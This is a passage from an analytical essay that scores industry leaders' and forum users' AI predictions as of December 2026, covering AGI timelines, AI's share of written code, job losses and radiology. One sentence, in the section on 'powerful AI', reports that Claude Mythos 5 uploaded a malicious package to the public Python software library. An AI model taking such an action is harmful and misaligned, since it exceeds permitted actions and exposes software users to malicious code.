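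Amodei has not yet missed a date for general ability, mainly because he has been careful about the level of ability he predicts and because most of his dates are still ahead. In 2024 and 2025, those dates centred on 2026 and early 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI is likely if AI systems keep improving predictably with more computing power and training (the "scaling laws") for another year or two. That puts the date in 2027 or 2028, about a year later than he was predicting twenty months earlier.

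Summaries of such predictions tend to leave out their conditions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes to Amodei a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two. In the sentence the article quotes, Amodei says AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential progress continues, "which is not certain".

Anthropic's spending gives some further evidence of how sure Amodei was. Patel asked him in early 2026 why the company was not buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei said he was fairly confident about the technology but less confident about how quickly customers would pay for it. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit money early. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027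 and its revenue came to $800 billion. He said the same would happen if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

In that last example, the technology itself arrives late, regardless of what customers do. Anthropic was protecting itself against its forecast being wrong by one year. That was prudent and consistent with Amodei calling the date a hunch, but a reader of "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" probably wouldn't guess that the company had hedged so heavily against a mid-2028 arrival.

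### How much of "powerful AI" exists in December 2026?

Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 has a few months left, but its definition is specific enough to check now. It lists four properties: intellectual capabilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; the ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work; the ability to reason autonomously through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks"; and the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

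The properties about interfaces and physical equipment are the easiest to accept as met, because Anthropic set no level of skill for either. AI agents now operate browsers, keyboards and mice. Gangwar mentions that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, which required it to navigate the internet. Researchers had also connected language models to laboratory robots before Anthropic wrote its definition. Both properties hold on a plain reading, but the physical one does not if the AI must run a laboratory as well as a good technician does.

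The prediction that AI would work autonomously over long periods has partly come true. Agents can work for hours without help and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic also expected them to work for weeks, on any kind of task, and to ask for clarification when needed, "much like a highly capable employee would". Software is the easiest case because an agent can run a program to find out whether it works.

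Whether the prediction came true depends mostly on its remaining part, the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. Of the four disciplines Anthropic named, three (mathematics, computer science and engineering) have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison has to mean the best people in each field. AI has met that standard in mathematics or is close to it, because AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The evidence that AI matches the best people is weaker in biology and engineering, where good ideas still have to be tested in experiments. The prediction covers "most disciplines", so mathematics and programming alone would not be enough. In June 2026 Amodei himself still thought powerful AI was a year or two away.

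The standard also depends on which of Amodei's definitions a scorer uses. His January essay has two requirements that Anthropic's 2025 list omits: companies must be able to run millions of copies of the system, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies must be able to work together as people do. The essay also requires the system to use its interfaces with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. A system could therefore meet Anthropic's list without meeting the essay's definition, although the company presented the list as the essay's idea.

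If early 2027 passes without such a system, Anthropic may have an explanation that few forecasters can offer, because its chief executive was trying to delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that AI "has been advancing drastically fast" since the summer, and calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026) listed voluntary steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve later ones.

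In the 2023 interview, Amodei said the main thing that could make his date wrong was a company or the industry slowing down for safety, or a government forcing it to. So he can fairly claim the exception for the 2023 forecast, though he hardly needs it. The March 2025 forecast has no such exception, and a late arrival should count as missed, with a note about why. The excuse is also weak so far, because a six-week delay to one model does not offset the recent speedup in Anthropic's work. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside assessment in November found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

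### Altman, Hassabis and Legg

Other leaders have been more cautious about dates, or at least harder to prove wrong. In 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", a quotation Taylor collected with the others in this group. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the deadline is firm, but the quotation doesn't define AGI, and "probably" is as hard to turn into a number as it was when Musk used it.

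Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead gave a clear definition of AGI and a loose date. His test is whether a system can invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. His examples were coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis (the original is a famous conjecture about prime numbers) and arriving at relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he said this was "probably like 3-5 years away", which means 2028 to 2030. AI's recent successes in mathematics, though impressive, have mostly settled questions that people had already posed, so they count for little under his definition.

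Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has for many years given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He restated it in 2025 as "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!" Unlike Musk, he kept the same date, so his long-range forecast became a short-range one as 2028 approached.

Legg's 50% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so no outcome can make it simply right or wrong. Someone who says "for sure" scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Predictions about AI made with certainty therefore have to come true more than three times in four to score better on average than 50% forecasts.

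A single 50% forecast can't be far wrong, but a forecaster who gives 50% for many separate events can be badly calibrated if nearly all or nearly none of them happen. Giving several dates for one event, as Amodei did in early 2026, is also riskier than giving a single date, as Legg does. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, later in the same conversation said "99%, 95%", and had a 50% hunch that it would take one to three years. If it arrives in 2032, the hunch will have a Brier score of 0.25 and the ten-year forecast a score close to 0 (lower is better), and Anthropic's March 2025 statement will have been wrong. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, the ten-year forecast will score 0.81 if he meant 90% and 0.98 if he meant 99%.

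Some executives' statements are too loose to score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, and no finite test could confirm that. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now heads the company Safe Superintelligence, expected AI that learns as well as a person in "five to twenty" years. That range is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it means nobody could call such AI late before 2045. Victor Taelin, the founder of a small software company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his firm would have AGI, objectively defined, by the end of 2025. Taylor marked the claim false. Taelin is one of the few company heads who offered money on such a date before anyone challenged him.

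At least one company's prediction seems to have been too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" about more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it admitted that it could be wrong. AI easily met the 2026 prediction. Its proofs of long-open theorems that year also seem to be significant discoveries, which would make OpenAI's 2028 date about two years too late. OpenAI did not name a human level, so this is not strictly a short-horizon claim, and it drew far less attention than Musk's dates.

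### The leaders who say AGI is already here

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, without giving a definition or a test. In November 2023, a New York Times summary archived by News Sniffer reported Musk's forecast of "less than three years" and Huang's estimate that the same milestone "would take at least a decade". Huang announced it in March 2026, about 28 months later.

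By his own account, Huang was much too pessimistic, and his delay ratio is at most 0.23. But he may instead have changed what he meant by AGI. The 2023 summary described a machine that solves problems like the human brain, while his 2026 statements came with no description, so nobody can tell whether AI advanced faster than he expected or he lowered his standard for AGI.

Accepting Huang's claim would change several verdicts. Musk's two predictions of AGI by the end of 2025 would have been met about three months late. Altman's forecast would have been met almost three years early, as his colleague Brockman apparently believes it has been. Hassabis's and Anthropic's claims would remain unresolved, because each came with a definition that Huang's announcement does not address.

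## What happened to predictions that AI would write the code or take the jobs?

Predictions about programming should be among the easiest short-horizon claims to score, because a software company can count how many lines of its code an AI wrote. By contrast, nobody can settle whether AGI has arrived without first agreeing on what it is. The best-known programming prediction, which Dario Amodei made in March 2025, has come due, but it has three reasonable readings, and each gives a different delay. Predictions about jobs are harder to score than those about programming, because an AI that can do a task does not always replace the person who used to do it.

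### What Amodei said about code

Amodei said in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

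He was less committed to AI writing "essentially all" code, saying only that this "may" happen, which nobody can refute. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that people often misread the prediction as meaning that he expected it.

Amodei immediately listed what programmers would still have to do: set the requirements, choose the overall design, fit the new code with other people's code, and judge whether the design was secure. He said AI would make programmers more productive while they still did these tasks, but he thought it would eventually do all of them. So he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would be out of work by September 2025, though some listeners seem to have understood him that way. That September he complained that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

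Amodei's forecast was bold even leaving aside job losses. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the code merged into the company's shared codebase was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code. Amodei predicted a jump to 90% within about seven months of that release.

He did not say whose code he meant. In a conversation about programming in general, "the code" most naturally means everyone's. Redwood Research interpreted the prediction charitably and scored it for Anthropic's code alone.

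### All the code in the world

By September 2025 AI was writing far less than 90% of all code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, collected figures from large companies. Microsoft's chief executive put the share there at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce gave a similar number. TechSpot reported that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025. All of these companies sell AI tools and have reason to use them heavily, so the worldwide share was presumably lower. Nolan also cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and a smaller share in other countries.

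In March 2026, when AI was predicted to be writing essentially all code, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub's pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes) at about 4% in February. In April, Google reported that AI wrote 75% of its new code, though its engineers still had to approve it.

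The figures have risen quickly since. Agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, and *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that developers surveyed by the toolmaker JetBrains put the fully AI-generated share of code at 47%. Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals about 2025 and got an average of 42%, but its question also covered code that AI had "significantly assisted". These numbers are similar mostly by accident, because the first counts pull requests drafted by agents, the second counts code that AI wrote alone, and the third also includes code that AI helped write. Nobody measures the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out.

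Still, no reasonable measure gives 90%. About 21 months have passed since the interview, and Amodei allowed at most six, so the delay ratio is already 3.5 and growing. The GitHub figures allow a rough estimate of its final value. Between March and September, the odds that an agent had drafted a given pull request slightly more than tripled, from 17:83 to about 40:60. If the odds keep growing at that rate, they will reach 90:10 around October 2027, some 31 months after the interview, for a delay ratio of about 5. This estimate could easily be off by a year, because adoption may stall among developers who dislike the tools, and a pull request that a person starts can also contain plenty of AI-written code.

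### Anthropic's own code

The prediction came much closer to being true at Anthropic, whose chief executive made it. Redwood Research assessed it in October 2025, about seven months after the interview, and estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines Anthropic merged. AI wrote about 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

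Amodei's statements that autumn were imprecise. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range in which his prediction could be either right or wrong. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said "on many teams". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed this to "most teams".

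AI's share of code depends a good deal on whether throwaway code counts. Programmers write many scripts that they run once and never merge, and AI is very good at writing these. Redwood Research thought that if such scripts counted, AI's share in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. But when people talk about how much code an engineer has written, they usually mean code that the company keeps.

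The analysis also estimates how badly Amodei's forecast did. "Three to six months" suggests that he thought 4.5 months was the most likely wait and that he saw about a 65% chance of success within six months. This gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The author, who had expected a miss, estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, meaning that he would have given the actual result slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. That is a fairly mild penalty, and the author was more troubled that Amodei called the prediction true when it was not.

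By January 2026 Anthropic staff had started to make stronger claims than Amodei. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code by hand for over two months and had submitted 22 pull requests in one day. He said "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%, with about 90% for Claude Code's own code, so Cherny's claim about his colleagues was too high. His statement about himself is probably reliable, so "essentially all" probably came true for at least one engineer some four months ahead of Amodei's twelve-month deadline.

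Across Anthropic as a whole, AI was not writing "essentially all" of the code in March 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, according to Anthropic. The company considers this number conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining code was generated automatically by other software. In the same month its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that "90 plus percent of our code" came from Claude Code, as Business Today (2026) reported. Anthropic says its leaders' higher figure includes scripts and experimental code. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, gave the share as 90%.

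The 90% prediction came true late at Anthropic. If scripts count, the company reached 90% no later than May 2026, 14 months after the interview, for a delay ratio of at most 2.3. If only merged lines count, it probably reached 90% between May and October, for a ratio of 2.3 to 3.2. Redwood Research's estimate of 9 to 15 months in total was closer than Amodei's, though perhaps still a little too short.

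### Lines of code and finished software

AI could also write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of the work. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts using AI to write 900 more, mostly tests and small tools she would not otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes as much as she did before, and the extra lines may be worth little.

Going by its published figures, something like this happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote just over 80% of that, the rest came to a little under 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024, when Claude wrote almost nothing. The figures alone therefore don't show that people there write less code than they used to. Statements like Cherny's suggest that many of them do, and that automatic tools produce much of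 the code Claude doesn't write.

A better measure is how much more a team gets done. If a team produces *m* times as much with AI as it would without, AI accounts for 1 − 1/*m* of its output. For AI to account for 90%, *m* has to be 10, which is the multiple Amodei gave Benioff for his teams in October 2025. Anthropic's evidence points to a smaller multiple. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise in code, assuming that its quality had not dropped, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. He notes that some of his colleagues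 disagree. Multiples between two and four mean that AI accounted for between half and three quarters of the output in the spring of 2026, which is remarkable for a year-old tool but less than 90%.

At ordinary companies the gains are much smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. A 30% gain means AI accounted for about 23% of finished output.

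The economists blame the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, and they estimate an "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value far below 1 means that neither is much use without the other. If, for illustration, the two inputs carry equal weight in the standard formula, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is the work AI does and *H* the work people do, both starting at 1. If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even if *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. To raise output further, a company would have to speed up the human work or hand it over to AI as well.

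Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside companies. They had data on 300 million pieces of work, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet done so. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Any rise in the number of tasks and projects they finished was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back.

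News coverage in October simplified these findings, with headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The results are consistent with a gain in finished work of up to 12%. The data also end in March 2026, before agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled. The economists measured the effect of a firm adopting the tools, not of each engineer using them, which probably makes the gains in code look smaller. The study is good evidence against 90% by the March deadline, but weaker evidence about December.

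Some of the extra work may be valuable without counting as a finished product. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes engineers who used agents for unfamiliar technologies, exploration and tasks they would otherwise have put off, and only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But when engineers described what slowed them down, 49% of the 67 answers mentioned poor output, including code that looked right but was not. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) went from about four million AI-generated lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase, and no one there could say what the lines were worth.

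| Reading of Amodei's claim | September 2025: 90%? | March 2026: essentially all? | December 2026: 90%? | Delay ratio for the 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Missed | Missed | Not yet, perhaps 40–50% | Over 3.5 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Missed, about 50% | Missed, 70–90% in January | Met late | 2.3–3.2 |
| Work done at Anthropic | Missed | Missed, at most about 75% | Probably not yet | Probably over 3.5 |

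### Writing the code without replacing the programmer

Anthropic came close to Amodei's 90% while it was still hiring, which helps separate what AI can do from whom it replaces. In the conversation with Benioff, Amodei said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, who spend their time on review and harder problems. Rao said in May 2026 that Anthropic had "hired a lot more people because of that" (Mishra, 2026, *Claude now writes over 90% of our code*). But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, and a company with flat sales might use the same tools to cut staff.

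Chen and Stratton looked for such cuts in their 718 firms and found none they could attribute to AI. Their data rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% after a firm adopts agents. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% would fit the data.

Most executives' predictions about jobs mix ability and replacement together, and many are still open.

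| Date | Claim | Deadline | Can AI do the work? | Have workers lost the jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: AI better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Missed | Missed |
| January 2025 | Altman: first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met | Not claimed |
| March 2025 | Amodei: any remote work a person can do | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due | Not claimed |
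| May 2025 | Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go | 2026 to 2030 | Not claimed separately | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Amodei: most or all of software engineering, start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet due | Not claimed |
| February 2026 | Suleyman: most office tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 | Not yet due | Not claimed |

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. The six-month mark passed in July, and the twelve-month mark is about a month away. Anthropic reported that by May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks the company's engineers gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and a person had chosen each task. In the same document, Anthropic said that code review had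 become a new bottleneck and that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals. In January, Amodei may be able to argue that AI does most of a software engineer's work at Anthropic. Doing all of it looks out of reach there, as does doing most of it at firms like those Chen and Stratton studied.

The predictions about all computer work have later deadlines. In the CFR interview, Amodei expected AI to do any remote work within "two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70% or 80% confidence. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a shorter timeline, telling the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer, including in law, accounting and marketing, within 12 to 18 months. Cherny expected the rest of the software industry to reach figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", with other computer work to follow. The JetBrains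 figure of 47%, reported eight months later, suggests that he misjudged how fast other companies would change.

### Radiologists

Hinton's prediction, made in 2016, is the oldest of these. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger graded him on employment, and by that measure he was plainly wrong, since demand for radiologists has stayed strong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year.

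Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even for image analysis alone, his prediction was not met within five years. His ten-year deadline passed this autumn, with the prediction at best partly met. Software now matches specialists at finding particular things in particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists to check for everything else an image might show.

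Radiologists would still have most of their work to do even if software could read images perfectly. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included talking to other doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If software took over all the reading, the same radiologists could handle at most 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many cases. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that factor, and doctors tend to order more scans when they are cheaper and faster.

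### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", a modest prediction by the standards of his industry. Programming agents did join the workforce that year. Anthropic's engineers began merging more code in 2025, when Claude could run programs instead of only suggesting lines for people to paste, and by the end of the year some of them had stopped writing code.

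The claim falls short on Altman's other condition, a material change in output. Companies that used agents saw a large change in lines of code, but the number of finished products hardly changed at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data, which run three months past the deadline. Anthropic is an exception, and "companies" could refer to only a handful. Altman also wrote "may", which allows for even a complete failure, so "partly met" is a fair verdict.

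Outside programming, companies sometimes announced that agents had replaced people and then changed their minds. The payments firm Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service staff. Fifteen months later it publicly backed away from the claim, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of evidence on AI-assisted programming. The review also cites a vendor's survey of more than 200 technology leaders, in which 92% trusted AI-generated code to be ready for use but 81% said it had caused more problems in live products.

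GitHub's totals also suggest that agents have so far added to human work more than they have replaced it. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Dividing those counts by agents' share of all pull requests gives totals of roughly 108 million in March and up to 275 million in September. Pull requests not started by an agent therefore seem to have risen too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though some of those will have come from people using AI in other ways.

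### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030, so the deadline has not yet passed.

So far the national figures are nowhere near this. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. In an American labour force of about 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean about ten million more people out of work than now. Reaching that by May 2030 would require unemployment to rise by about 250,000 people a month, about fifty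 times the monthly layoffs in Goldman's count.

Layoff counts are a poor test of this claim, however. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or keep quiet when AI was the reason. More importantly, a firm that wants fewer junior staff usually stops hiring them, and layoff counts don't include graduates who never get an offer. The HRD America report says that hiring has stalled, and Nolan notes that openings for entry-level software engineers have fallen while AI has taken over more of the coding. She adds that other things are also affecting the job market and that nobody has firmly linked the two trends.

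The best early evidence for Amodei's prediction comes from payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. This pattern is consistent with AI being able to do the tasks that companies give to beginners, the group Amodei was talking about. But the decline is far smaller than the half he predicted, and interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of it.

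Goldman's economists see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. They also estimate that construction connected with data centers employs 319,000 more people than its trend, which exceeds all the layoffs in their count. Junior designers can't easily move into construction, so their occupation could shrink by half while the national unemployment rate stayed near 4%. Judging Amodei's claim in 2030 will therefore require separate figures for young office workers as well as the unemployment rate he named, since he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

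## How did predictions by researchers, commentators and forum users turn out?

Reporters record what Elon Musk and Dario Amodei say about AGI, but few people track the dates that independent researchers, columnists and anonymous posters give. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, is one of the few, and has published a collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong for each year since 2023. The collections for 2023 and 2025 contain about a hundred claims in total.

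### How Taylor collects claims

Taylor explains in *2023 in AI predictions* that when she sees a prediction about AI with a deadline, she sets an email reminder for that day. She lists each year's claims by deadline and later grades them. She prefers specific claims about the near future because she can check them sooner.

Taylor records claims before anyone knows how they will turn out, so her list can include correct predictions. This is an advantage over the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, which starts from failed ones. But she records only the claims she happens to see, and she calls the result a convenience sample.

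A commenter on the 2023 collection complained that it left out people who thought AGI was far away. Taylor replied that long timelines had seemed like the default view to her, and that people around her were making many specific claims that AGI would come soon. She then added some forecasts of a later arrival, including "centuries" from the economist Robin Hanson. The commenter also pointed out that some distinguished experts had put the chance of AGI by 2027 below 1%, and that those forecasts could fail badly too.

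Some of Taylor's entries are hardly predictions. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in 2023 that forecasters on the website Metaculus had cut their estimate of the time left until "weak AGI" from 20 years to three. Taylor included this but warned that people who pass on a forecast may not share it. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked when the last person who would ever be employable at intellectual work was born: "2016? 2020?" Taylor added 18 years to the first date and listed the question under 2034.

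In the 2025 collection, Taylor graded twelve claims about that year and concluded that they mostly overestimated AI. Nine expected too much, and a tenth, about how developers would train their models, was half right. In the other two, which expected little of AI, Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks from a list he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Taylor herself underestimated AI on a word puzzle. She noted that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI, so overestimates were likely from the start.

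Ten months later, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected too little. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Both findings can be right, because Todd scored whole groups, including cautious people, while Taylor scored individuals who had made bold claims. Todd could also count progress made in 2026, when some of the claims that Taylor had marked false came true.

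### Eighteen claims, scored again

The table gives verdicts as of December 2026 for 18 claims from Taylor's two collections. A few are technical forecasts that don't mention human-level performance.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the gears to ascension", 2023 | Weak AGI sets off long-awaited breakthroughs, and making AI safe becomes urgent | March 2024 | Missed |
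| John Pressman, 2023 | Most parties see the alignment problem as solved or nearly so (80%) | October 2024 | Missed |
| Siqi Chen, 2023 | You will be dead or "have a god as a servant" | November 2026 | Missed |
| teortaxesTex, 2024 | A model as good as OpenAI's o3 fits in 256 GB of memory | September 2025 | Met late |
| Jack Gallagher, 2024 | Most developers stop using Adam, the standard training algorithm | October 2025 | Partly met |
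| Aidan McLaughlin, 2024 | An OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem (60%) | End of 2025 | Met late |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company has AI that proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | Missed |
| @kimmonismus, 2025 | The agent Manus replaces half of all office jobs | Six months | Missed |
| Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI becomes able to cause a disaster | End of 2025 | Missed, arguably met late |
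| Testingthewaters, 2025 | A small model matches GPT-4 and never stops learning | Six months | Missed |
| @chatgpt21, 2025 | AI scores 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | During 2026 | Met, or met some months late |
| Kevin Roose, 2025 | At least one AI company says it has built AGI | End of 2027 | Partly met |
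| Emad Mostaque, 2025 | AI does any screen-based job better, faster and cheaper | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| David Patterson, 2025 | AI can do all jobs | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Victor Taelin, 2025 | AGI, "more likely than not" | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| David Shapiro, 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Of the first fourteen claims, eight failed, though whether Brundage's failed is debatable. Two came true late, two are partly true, and Schrittwieser's came true on time. Schmidt's came true either on time or a few months late, depending on when in 2025 he made it. These proportions are weak evidence about forum predictions in general, because the sample favours checkable claims.

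### Claims that came true late

Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, thought in 2024 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. No model solved one in 2025, so Taylor marked the claim false.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This fulfilled McLaughlin's prediction eight months late. An internal system found the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and OpenAI also released a formal version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day.

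OpenAI announced its first o-series model in September 2024, so McLaughlin allowed 12 to 16 months. The proof took 20 to 24, a delay ratio of 1.5 to 1.7. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18, a ratio of 1 to 3, and McLaughlin's claim fits within that range. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast by the AI Futures Project, has a similar ratio so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%.

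His Brier score is 0.36, which is poor, but it would be the same if the proof had taken another fifty years, so it doesn't reflect that he was nearly right. The system did not belong to the o-series, but a change of product names seems a poor reason to mark the claim wrong.

Nobody has collected the $1 million yet, so a prediction that an AI would win a Millennium Prize, rather than just solve one of the problems, would not yet have come true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explains that its rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness, and calls the "unhurried" process valuable. By the date of that statement, December 4, AI had also produced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems.

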